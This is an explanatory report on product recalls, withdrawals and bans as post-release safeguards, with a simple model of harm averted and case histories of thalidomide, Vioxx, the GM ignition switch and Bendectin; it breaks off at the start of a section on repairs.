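# Recalls and market withdrawals as safeguards, and what happens when a release cannot be undone

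## What a recall is and what it takes for granted

A product recall is an action to retrieve, repair, replace or disable units of a product that users already have. It is one of several powers for taking harmful products off the market. Regulators in the United States and Europe rely heavily on these powers because companies there may sell medicines, cars, toys and appliances after limited testing, and some faults appear only in use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food, medicines and medical devices, and counts more than 83,000 recalled products between 2014 and 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees road vehicles. According to an older NHTSA brochure, more than 390 million vehicles and 42 million child car seats had been recalled since 1966.

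Figures of this size make recalls look routine, but they don't show how much harm recalls prevent, because a recall comes after the sale and so after some of the injuries. A recall is a backstop, a safeguard that acts after release on harms that testing missed. How far anyone can rely on it depends on how reversible the release is, meaning how far people can undo it and its effects at a bearable cost and in time to matter. A faulty toaster is far easier to take back than a chemical that has reached the groundwater.

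### Recall, market withdrawal, ban and suspension

In an ordinary car recall, a driver gets a letter from the carmaker and takes the car to a dealer, who replaces the faulty part for free. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a guide for owners, a recall happens when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a vehicle, tire, car seat or other piece of equipment creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails minimum safety standards. The manufacturer must then repair it, replace it, offer a refund or, rarely, buy the vehicle back, so the driver usually keeps the car. Many recalls happen where the product is already located, without returning it to the factory. The FDA gives the example of an MRI scanner that is too large to move.

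The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers household goods, uses the word just as broadly. In its *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021), CPSC asks companies to say "recall" for any voluntary safety action that involves removing, repairing, inspecting, discarding or updating a product after a consumer has bought it. CPSC staff prefer the word because they think no other gets as much attention.

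A market withdrawal ends the supply of a product, by the maker's choice or on a regulator's order. In 1997 the FDA requested the withdrawal of two popular weight-loss drugs, fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, because of serious heart risks, according to a guide for patients (Le, 2021). A withdrawal stops future sales, but on its own it does nothing about the products people already have at home.

A ban makes it illegal for anyone to make, sell or use a whole class of product. The *Consumer Product Safety Act*, the statute under which CPSC works, lists butyl nitrite, a liquid that people inhale for a brief high, as a banned hazardous product.

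A suspension is a temporary halt to supply while someone investigates or prepares a repair. For example, the US vehicle-safety statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, forbids anyone to sell a vehicle with a safety defect once formal notice of the defect has gone out. A dealer with an affected new car can sell it after the repair. For household goods, the equivalent is a "stop sale" message instructing every distributor and retailer to quarantine their stock until the company and CPSC decide what to do with it.

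Official definitions don't match these four terms neatly, and the FDA's match least well. US federal regulations, in eCFR's *Title 21*, define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law and against which it would take legal action, such as seizure. The same regulations define a "market withdrawal" as a removal or correction that involves a minor violation or none, as when a firm rotates its stock. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* also counts as a market withdrawal the removal of a product that somebody tampered with, when there is no sign of a manufacturing fault. The two diet drugs fit poorly in the FDA's market withdrawal category, and Le calls their removal a recall. Below, "market withdrawal" has its ordinary, broader sense.

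The FDA sorts these actions by how serious the violation is, and it also grades recalls by danger, from Class I, where serious injury or death is reasonably probable, to Class III, where any harm to health is unlikely. EU law instead sorts the actions by where the product is. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's general law on consumer product safety, defines a recall as any measure aimed at the return of a product that has already reached the consumer, and a withdrawal as any measure that keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. This is close to the everyday distinction, though "return" is too narrow, because the same law also accepts repair as a remedy, including repair by a software update. The EU's AI Act explicitly includes more than return in its definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page,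 the recall of an AI system covers its return to the provider and also "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it.

### Why regulators need a backstop

Testing before sale misses some faults, and more careful testing would catch only some of those. A rare harm shows up only among many users and a slow one only after years, but a test has few users and ends early. *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), describes these limits in clinical trials of medicines, and *Step 5*, FDA's account of its monitoring after approval, calls complete safety information at the time of approval "impossible". Cars get less outside scrutiny before sale than drugs do, because carmakers, not NHTSA, certify that their vehicles comply. According to the CPSC handbook, a product can also be defective even if it meets every standard and the factory built it exactly as designed.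 EU authorities may likewise act against a product that conforms to the relevant standards if evidence shows that it is dangerous.

Every extra year of testing keeps useful products from people who would benefit, so regulators have mostly settled for allowing products to be sold on incomplete knowledge and watching for harm afterwards. This is called post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of reports and data on harm after a product is on sale. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist quoted in The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet*, says that approving drugs on incomplete information "is not a flaw", but that problems will inevitably emerge. That seems right, but the defence works only if someone can deal with those problems when they emerge.

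### Five conditions

For the backstop to work, five things have to hold.

1. People notice the harm and trace it to the product.
2. Someone has the power to stop the supply, and uses it.
3. The maker or the authorities can find the units already sold.
4. Removing or repairing a unit ends the harm that it causes.
5. Users can do without the product, for good or until the repair.

Many detailed provisions of product-safety statutes make most sense as attempts to secure one item on such a list, although the statutes do not set out the list itself.

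Tracing a harm to a product is often harder than noticing the harm. The cause is plain when a toaster catches fire, but a heart attack in a patient who takes a painkiller looks like any other heart attack. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx over a link to heart attacks and strokes five years after the drug was approved, according to Insurance Journal's *Regulators Urged to Monitor Safety Throughout Drug’s Lifecycle* (2012). To shorten this delay for consumer goods, US law requires a firm to tell CPSC about a product that could create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if the firm has not yet identified a defect or a root cause.

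The power to stop supply varies a good deal between products. Under eCFR's *Subpart E—Infant Formula Recalls*, once the FDA determines that an adulterated or misbranded formula presents a risk to health, the manufacturer must immediately recall it, including from shops. CPSC has less power. Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that the agency can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court, so in most cases CPSC tries to negotiate first. As an incentive, staff skip the preliminary finding that a product is a substantial hazard if the company stops sales at once and proposes an adequate remedy. A company that contests a recall can presumably delay it, and the product may stay on sale meanwhile.

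Measures that stop supply, such as import bans and suspensions of a firm's registration, do not affect products already sold, according to Mondaq's *Recent FDA Recall Highlights & Developments*, a guide by lawyers for companies. Recalling those products requires knowing where they are. Carmakers can merge their purchase records with state registration data. Makers of car seats and other equipment have no state register to use, and must notify the distribution chain and whatever purchasers they know of. EU law requires a type, batch or serial number on consumer products (or on the packaging, if the product is too small) and obliges sellers that hold customers' data to use it for recall notices. Batch numbers also save money, because a company that can identify the bad units need not recall the whole line.

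Repair, replacement and refund all assume that the harm comes from the individual unit and stops when that unit is fixed or removed. This is true of a tire, but not of a pollutant already in rivers and blood, or of an AI model whose published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can copy again. The FDA even counts patient monitoring as a "correction", though it barely is one, since the doctor may only be watching for problems from a device that stays in place.

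A recall also depends on people being able to do without the product. An EU recall notice must tell consumers to stop using the product immediately, which is easy with a toy. It is harder with a car. NHTSA's online lookup has a separate status for recalled cars whose remedy is not yet available, and an owner who commutes in one must keep driving it or find another way to work. Le advises patients to talk to their healthcare provider before they stop taking a recalled medicine, since stopping may also be dangerous. This dependence probably makes regulators less willing to stop supply, because a regulator who expects hospitals or commuters to suffer from a recall has a reason to wait for better evidence.

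### A simple model of averted harm

These conditions usually hold to some degree, and the simple arithmetic model below illustrates how much the degree matters. The model is this report's own and isn't taken from any source.

Suppose that a company sells N units at once and that each causes h harms a year on average. After D years the supply stops, and at that moment the company corrects a share c of the units. This share is the completion rate, the proportion of recalled units that owners have returned or that the maker has repaired or replaced. Left alone, the units would have lasted another L years. Then:

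Harm without a recall = N·h·(D + L)

Harm averted = N·h·c·L

Share averted = c·L / (D + L)

The population size and the hazard rate cancel out of the last line, so the share averted depends only on timing and completion.

Suppose N = 1,000,000 units and h = 1 in 100,000, which gives ten harms a year. With D = 3 and L = 7, the units would cause 100 harms over their ten-year life. Thirty of these happen before the stop, so a recall cannot prevent them. Perfect completion would avert the other 70, while a completion rate of 0.7 averts 49 and leaves 21 in units that nobody corrected. The recall with a 0.7 completion rate therefore averts just under half of the total harm, although most people would call it successful.

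Now let D double to 6 while total life stays at ten years, so that L falls to 4.

| Case | Harms before the stop | Harms after it, in uncorrected units | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3, L = 7, c = 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 49 |
| D = 6, L = 4, c = 0.7 | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| D = 3, L = 7, c = 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

The later recall averts 28 harms, compared with 49 for the earlier one. The middle column shows fewer people harmed after the later recall (12, compared with 21), so anyone who judged the recalls by those injuries alone would think the later one was better, even though total harms rise from 51 to 72.

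Stopping sooner and raising the completion rate can partly substitute for each other. In the base case, stopping a year sooner averts seven more harms, and so does raising the completion rate by ten percentage points. When D reaches 6, stopping a year sooner still averts seven more harms, but raising completion by ten points averts only four. Tracking down owners therefore averts more harm when the alarm comes early.

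A hazard this rare is hard to detect early. A test of 1,000 units for a full year would have about a one in a hundred chance of producing any cases. After the product is sold, ten cases a year occur, scattered among a million users. Taking three years to notice them, agree on the cause and act would not be obviously slow.

When c falls to zero, the share averted is zero whatever D is, and all 100 harms happen even if detection is quick. Quick detection may still protect people who have not yet bought the product, but the model leaves out this benefit by treating every unit as sold on the first day. In practice, sales continue over time, and a market withdrawal prevents the harm that unsold units would have caused. With a ten-year life and the same hazard, every 100,000 units kept from sale mean ten fewer harms. Withdrawal accounts for nearly all the harm averted with a medicine that patients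 finish within a month, while retrieval accounts for most of it with a car that stays on the road for a decade or more.

The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that the hazard is constant. If a part grows more dangerous as it wears, a recall prevents more harm than the formula suggests, because more of the harm would happen after the stop. Most of the harm happens before any realistic stop if faulty units tend to fail in their first months.

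The model's figure of 49 averted harms is correct only if the last two conditions also hold. If the repair removes only half of the hazard, the figure falls to 24.5. It also falls to 24.5 if the repair is perfect but owners, without the product for those seven years, use a substitute that is half as dangerous. If the substitute is more dangerous than the recalled product, the recall adds to the harm, and a higher completion rate increases that harm further.

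## Noticing the harm and deciding to stop the sale

The sooner someone notices the danger and stops the sale, the more harm a recall can prevent. Medicines have the best records on both steps, because researchers have reviewed and dated hundreds of withdrawals.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a company tests a new medicine on 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure. The true rate of liver failure could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to about 1,000 cases among a million users. This estimate uses the rule of three. If n people take a drug and none has a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed to have no complications.

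The rule comes from a short calculation. If each patient has a probability p of the injury, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it, is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. But a trial can easily miss a harm that occurs at a rate far below the limit. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of producing no cases, and about 100 cases would later occur among a million users.

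Most medicines reach the market after tests on fewer than 3,000 people. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023, and counts the people who had received at least one dose of each before approval. The table applies the rule of three to the median counts. Orphan medicines are for rare diseases.

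| Type of medicine | Median number of people tested | Highest rate compatible with no cases | Cases per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,257 | about 300 |
| Non-orphan medicines | 1,787 | 1 in 596 | about 1,700 |
| Orphan medicines | 333 | 1 in 111 | about 9,000 |

Few orphan medicines will ever have a million users, and people with a serious disease and no other treatment may reasonably accept more risk. But harm is becoming harder to catch before sale because new medicines are tested on fewer people. According to Bouwman and colleagues, the median number of people studied before sale, across all new medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

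Harms that develop slowly are even harder to notice. The international guideline on medicines for long-term use calls for at least 1,000 people, but only 100 of them need to take the drug for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular injury, up to 3% of patients could still suffer it within a year. The guideline includes no reasoning for its thresholds.

Harm is harder to notice when the drug causes an injury that people also have without it. Heart attacks, for example, happen in any large trial, so researchers must compare the rates in people who take the drug and people who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% a year, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group for a year. A drug that doubled the rate from 1% to 2% would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year per million users.

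### Reports from doctors and patients

Once a medicine is on sale, regulators depend largely on spontaneous reporting. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused an injury reports it to the authorities or the manufacturer, without needing proof. According to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to set up such systems, in the 1960s. Companies must also pass on the reports they receive, and international rules give them 15 days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening.

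Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies, in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. For serious reactions the median was 95%, so doctors don't appear to report these more reliably than others. According to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, doctors in Canada reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. The same review describes an Australian hospital where staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so reporting rates vary a lot.

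Nor do the reports come with a count of how many people took the drug and were fine. An analyst who sees 12 reports of liver failure cannot turn them into a rate. One way round this is to compare the drug with other drugs in the same database and ask whether liver failure makes up an unusually large share of its reports. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events | Total |
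|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 12 of the new drug's 600 reports (2%) and 1,000 of the 200,000 reports on other drugs (0.5%). Dividing 2% by 0.5% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride* gives the general formula, and the European Medicines Agency uses the ratio, according to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*. Analysts usually treat a drug and an event as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from chance, is at least 4. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* follows this convention. The new drug's chi-squared statistic is about 24,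 so it meets all three criteria by a wide margin.

A signal is only a reason to investigate. The ratio depends on what else people report, so a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. If publicity about nausea brought in 1,800 more reports of nausea with the new drug, liver failure would fall to 12 of 2,400 reports, the ratio would drop to 1, and the signal would disappear, even though the number of liver failures hadn't changed.

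Harm is even harder to detect when it takes the form of a common disease. Suppose that 30 of the drug's 600 reports concern heart attacks, compared with 8,000 of the 200,000 reports on other drugs. Heart attacks then make up 5% of the drug's reports and 4% of the others, a ratio of 1.25, which is far too low to attract attention. Yet the drug might be causing thousands of heart attacks that doctors attribute to age or smoking and never report.

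Analysts can also compare the number of reported cases with the number expected without the drug, as *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends. If an injury normally affects 1 person in 100,000 and 100,000 people take the drug, they would expect one case. Ten reported cases would be nearly impossible by chance, whatever the reporting rate. If the same users normally had heart attacks at a rate of 1% a year, analysts would expect 1,000 cases in a year, and a difference of ten could easily be due to chance.

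Even when many reports link a drug to a harm, the drug may not be the cause. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example from the class of painkillers that included Vioxx. Doctors tend to prescribe these painkillers to patients who are already prone to stomach bleeding, so bleeding can look like an effect of the drug when the risk of bleeding was the reason for prescribing it. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem, but trials cost money and take time.

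### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. Some of their children were born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk. This condition, phocomelia, is so rare that most doctors would never expect to see a case. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked the injuries to the drug and warned the company, which withdrew it in Germany within about two weeks. In December, after the withdrawal, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, published the same suspicion in a letter to *The Lancet*.

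Doctors established the link by comparing notes, without needing a large trial. Recognizing it still took four years, and thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The link was hard to spot because mothers had taken the tablets months before the birth, the cases appeared in different hospitals, and nobody was collecting them centrally. Before Lenz contacted Grünenthal, the company had also received reports of nerve damage in adults who took thalidomide, but had kept selling it.

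Vioxx, Merck's brand of rofecoxib, caused an injury that looked the same as it did in people who had never taken the drug. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. Merck marketed it as less damaging to the stomach than older painkillers and ran a trial called VIGOR to show this. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, a high dose, or naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed them for a median of nine months.

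In the VIGOR trial, rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach and gut complications compared with naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The November 2000 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20, which the journal's editors criticised five years later. Since VIGOR had no placebo group, nobody could tell from it alone whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, that naproxen protects the heart much as aspirin does. This was reasonable to consider, but to account for a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than anyone had shown for aspirin.

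The evidence that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib (Vioxx) came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug prevents growths in the colon. Researchers gave 2,586 people with a history of such growths either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo, and planned to treat them for three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years (relative risk 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after some 80 million people had taken it.

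Nobody knows how many of them the drug harmed. David Graham, an epidemiologist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They applied relative risks from the trials to background rates of disease and to the number of prescriptions. In an FDA memorandum a few months earlier, Graham had estimated about 28,000 extra cases for 1999 to 2003. That estimate used lower relative risks, from a study of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan, and compared Vioxx with celecoxib, a similar painkiller.

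These ranges probably understate the uncertainty. APPROVe's confidence interval runs from 19% more events to 211% more, and its patients took the drug daily for far longer than many ordinary users did. Even the low estimate is more than twice the number of children thalidomide injured. Vioxx probably caused this harm without any individual doctor noticing anything unusual.

An analysis by Peter Jüni and colleagues, also in *The Lancet*, suggests that the withdrawal came almost four years late. They pooled the trials in the order in which their results had become available and calculated that by the end of 2000 patients on rofecoxib had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. They also reviewed observational studies of naproxen and found at most a small protective effect. The case was less clear to people at the time, because the evidence was a few dozen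 heart attacks from trials with different comparison drugs. Opinion stayed divided even after APPROVe. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx return to sale, but Merck never brought it back.

### Who can order a stop

Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order from the FDA. US law doesn't let the FDA order recalls of most medicines, so the agency asks the company, which usually agrees. In June 2017, for example, the FDA asked Endo to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller that people were dissolving and injecting, and Endo announced a month later that it would. Before 2007 the agency couldn't even order a new safety warning on a label. It negotiated with Merck for more than a year before the VIGOR results appeared on the Vioxx label in April 2002.

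The powers differ by product and by jurisdiction:

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The FDA can request a recall of most medicines, and can order one for vaccines and other biological products, and for controlled drugs such as opioids, if the danger is serious. It can withdraw approval after offering a hearing. | The European Commission can suspend or revoke an EU-wide approval. National authorities can prohibit supply and have a medicine withdrawn from their own markets. |
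| Medical devices | The FDA can order a company to stop distribution of a device that is likely to cause serious harm or death, and after offering a hearing can order a recall. | National authorities can require the maker to act, and can ban, withdraw or recall the device if it does not. |
| Vehicles | NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation in which the maker can respond. | National authorities can order a recall, and the Commission can order measures across the EU. |

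Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years, because a company that objects can demand a hearing and the drug generally stays on sale in the meantime. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of Makena, a drug against premature birth that the FDA approved in 2011 on early evidence. A later trial found no meaningful benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company resisted, and the agency did not reach its final decision until 2023. But the US health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an "imminent hazard". This happened in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

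NHTSA has firmer legal powers but rarely uses them, because a contested order could lead to a long court case. In June 2013 the agency asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million Jeeps whose fuel tanks could catch fire in rear-end crashes. Chrysler publicly refused, then two weeks later agreed to a smaller campaign covering about 1.6 million. In the EU, carmakers dealt only with national authorities until the Volkswagen emissions scandal revealed how little some of those authorities had checked. A 2018 regulation gave the Commission its own powers, including fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

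Companies therefore make most of these decisions themselves, under varying pressure from regulators. This makes statistics on who "withdrew" a product unreliable. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) identified 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026, and classed 88 as discontinued by the manufacturer and 78 as withdrawn by the FDA. They listed rofecoxib among the drugs the FDA banned, although Merck announced the withdrawal itself. The group discontinued by manufacturers includes both drugs that damaged the liver and drugs that had stopped selling, and companies often gave no reason.

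### What it costs to act early or late

A company that stops selling a product early loses sales immediately, and it may be wrong about the harm. Merck sold about $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, and its shares lost more than a quarter of their value on the day it withdrew the drug. Delay leads to more injured customers and more documents showing that the company knew, but the manager who delayed may have moved on before anyone sues. In 2007, three years after the withdrawal, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits over Vioxx, which was less than two years of sales at the 2003 rate.

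Leaving a dangerous medicine on sale produces identifiable victims and hearings in Congress, whereas few patients harmed by the withdrawal of a useful one will know that the decision hurt them. This difference may push regulators to withdraw medicines too readily, but other pressures discourage them from acting. The officials who judge the danger often belong to the agency that approved the product, and the company can challenge them in court if they act on weak evidence. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, counts the structure of regulatory agencies among the causes of late withdrawals, along with the way companies design and report their trials.

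General Motors (GM) is the most thoroughly documented example of delay inside a company. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related cars, the ignition switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported the history in 2014.

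A GM engineer approved the ignition switch in 2002 although it was weaker than the company's own specification. By 2005 customers and journalists were reporting stalls. GM staff classed the stalls as an inconvenience, reasoning that a driver could still steer and brake, so they weighed possible repairs against the cost. They rejected a redesign and sent dealers a bulletin about heavy key rings. According to Valukas, the people who classed the stalls as an inconvenience did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

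In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but left the part number unchanged, so when GM's investigators later noticed that airbags were failing in older Cobalts and not in newer ones, their records showed no difference in the switch. A Wisconsin state trooper had connected the switch with the airbags in a 2007 crash report, and GM had a copy in its files for years. NHTSA staff looked at the airbag failures that year and decided against a formal investigation. The explanation emerged in 2013, when an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and found that they differed.

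GM began the recall in February 2014 and extended it to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. Valukas described a company in which committees passed the problem around and no one took responsibility for it. US prosecutors were harsher about the period just before the recall. In a 2015 settlement, GM agreed to pay $900 million and admitted that it had known of the safety defect for about 20 months without telling NHTSA, although the law allows only five working days to report one.

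In the GM case, noticing the harm and deciding to act are hard to separate. The company had the complaints, the crash reports and the design drawings, but for years different people held them. As long as staff called the stalls an inconvenience, nobody had to make a decision about safety. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed but a small sum for a company of its size.

### How long withdrawals take

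Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson at the University of Oxford reviewed 462 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. They found the drugs by searching regulators' websites, reference works and a World Health Organization list for *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), the largest of their reviews. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, accounting for 81 of the drugs. For each drug, they looked up when a report of the reaction was first published, when the drug was first withdrawn in any country, and what evidence existed by then.

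For 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which describe individual patients or small groups. Systematic reviews of trials supported only six withdrawals. The share that relied on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last figure is based on just 26 drugs. A case report is sometimes enough, as when a patient dies within minutes of an injection. But a collection of case reports proves very little about an injury like a heart attack, which may be one reason drugs that cause such injuries stay on the market for so long.

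Countries seldom agreed on which drugs to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Metamizole, a painkiller that can destroy white blood cells, shows how erratic these decisions can be. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952, Norway and Sweden ended its sale in 1974, Sweden readmitted it in 1995 and removed it again in 1999, and other countries kept it with a new label. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the British market in 1997 because of liver damage, but it stayed on sale in the United States until 2000, with advice that patients have their livers monitored.

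Onakpoya and colleagues found the fewest withdrawals per country in Africa, about 1.2 compared with 6.2 in Europe. They attribute this to weak regulators and poor monitoring. That is plausible, but their calculation assumes that a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across its continent, and some of the drugs may never have been sold in the other countries.

The three reviews seem to disagree about the delay between the first report and the withdrawal:

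| Drugs in the sample | Start of the delay | Delay until the first withdrawal, unless stated otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 462 withdrawn in at least one country | First published report of the reaction | Median 6 years; 3 years for drugs launched after 1960 |
| 95 withdrawn at least partly because of deaths | First reported death | More than 2 years in 47% of the 81 cases launched after 1950 |
| 40 withdrawn in every country where they were sold | First published report of the reaction | Median 1 year until worldwide withdrawal |

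Much of the difference comes from which drugs are in each sample. The 462 include many old medicines whose dangers doctors described before most countries had a working drug regulator. In an extreme case from the review of deaths, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), a doctor reported a fatal phenobarbital poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. That review also counts from the first reported death, which may come well after the first report of a milder reaction, so its delay for the same drug should be shorter.

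The 40 drugs with a median of one year all came to market after 1950. In Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the manufacturer alone acted first in 27 cases, compared with seven for regulators. A manufacturer can end supply everywhere with one decision, and is most likely to do so when the evidence against the drug seems too strong to contest. The one-year median therefore describes how fast a withdrawal can go when the manufacturer stops defending the drug.

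The six-year figure is a better guide to withdrawals in general, but for a recent drug three years is closer, and even that is probably too optimistic. A drug launched in 2005 could enter a list ending in 2013 only if it was withdrawn within eight years, so the slow cases among recent drugs are missing. Hindsight creates a bias in the other direction, because the first report was identified with the knowledge that the suspicion had led to a withdrawal. Regulators at the time saw that report among many others that came to nothing, so some of the delay was time that any careful person would have needed.

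Reports of harm now appear sooner after launch, but among drugs launched after 1960 the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened. Better surveillance has evidently not been enough to speed up decisions. For deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues found no improvement over 60 years. They suggest that an agency could suspend a drug temporarily while it investigates a reported death. The makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, did something similar when they took it off the market after deaths and later brought it back with safeguards. If the alarm turns out to be false, a temporary stop does less harm than a permanent one, although patients who depend on the drug still have to manage without it.

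These delays all concern drugs that were eventually withdrawn, but regulators usually respond to new evidence of harm with something milder. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA let onto the market between 2011 and 2020 on preliminary evidence of benefit. By April 2025 the agency had taken some safety action on 36 of them (69%), at a median of 2.2 years from approval to the first action. Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The FDA added a warning or precaution to the labels of 33 drugs and a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the labels of six.

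*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older finding that about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. That count left out ordinary label warnings, which the 69% includes. Without them, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) would qualify, so the two studies give no reason to think that drugs have become more dangerous. Mooghali and colleagues also found that where the FDA had required safety analyses as part of the follow-up study, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 where it had not. The agency may have required these analyses because it already suspected trouble, but it is also likely that people found more harm because they were looking for it.

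### Bendectin and the opposite error

A faster trigger would also remove more harmless products. Bendectin was a tablet for nausea in pregnancy that combined an antihistamine, doxylamine, with vitamin B6. It went on sale in the United States in 1956, and at its peak perhaps a quarter or more of pregnant American women took it. After thalidomide, people naturally suspected that such a drug might deform babies. Birth defects of some kind occur in about 3 in 100 births whatever the mother takes, so among Bendectin's millions of users, tens of thousands were bound to have a child with a defect, and many of them sued.

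The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, won most of the cases that reached a verdict, but the lawsuits and insurance became too expensive, and it stopped production in June 1983. Bindel and Seifert list doxylamine among the popular drugs that the maker, not the FDA, removed. By 1983 researchers had published much evidence in the drug's favour, and more followed. In 1994 Paul McKeigue and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found a relative risk of birth defects of 0.95 for babies exposed to Bendectin, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. That result rules out anything resembling thalidomide, though not a tiny effect or an effect on one rare defect.

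The withdrawal provided another test, because if Bendectin had caused a noticeable share of birth defects, they should have become less common once women stopped taking it. In 2003, Jeffrey Kutcher and colleagues compared the national figures and found no such fall. They also found that the rate at which pregnant women went to hospital with severe nausea and vomiting had doubled.

US law had not prevented the tablet's return. The FDA never revoked the approval, and in 1999 it determined that the company had not withdrawn Bendectin for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Canadian women could buy an equivalent throughout. But a company that brought the drug back to the United States would have taken on its reputation, and perhaps its lawsuits. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in April 2013, under the name Diclegis, nearly 30 years after Merrell Dow had stopped making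 Bendectin.

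## Finding and repairing what has been sold

Once a company decides to recall a product, it must find the units and persuade their owners to have them repaired. Cars should be among the easiest products to find, because every state registers them. Even so, roughly a third of recalled cars in the United States remain unrepaired more than a year after the repair becomes available.

### From the defect report to the repair

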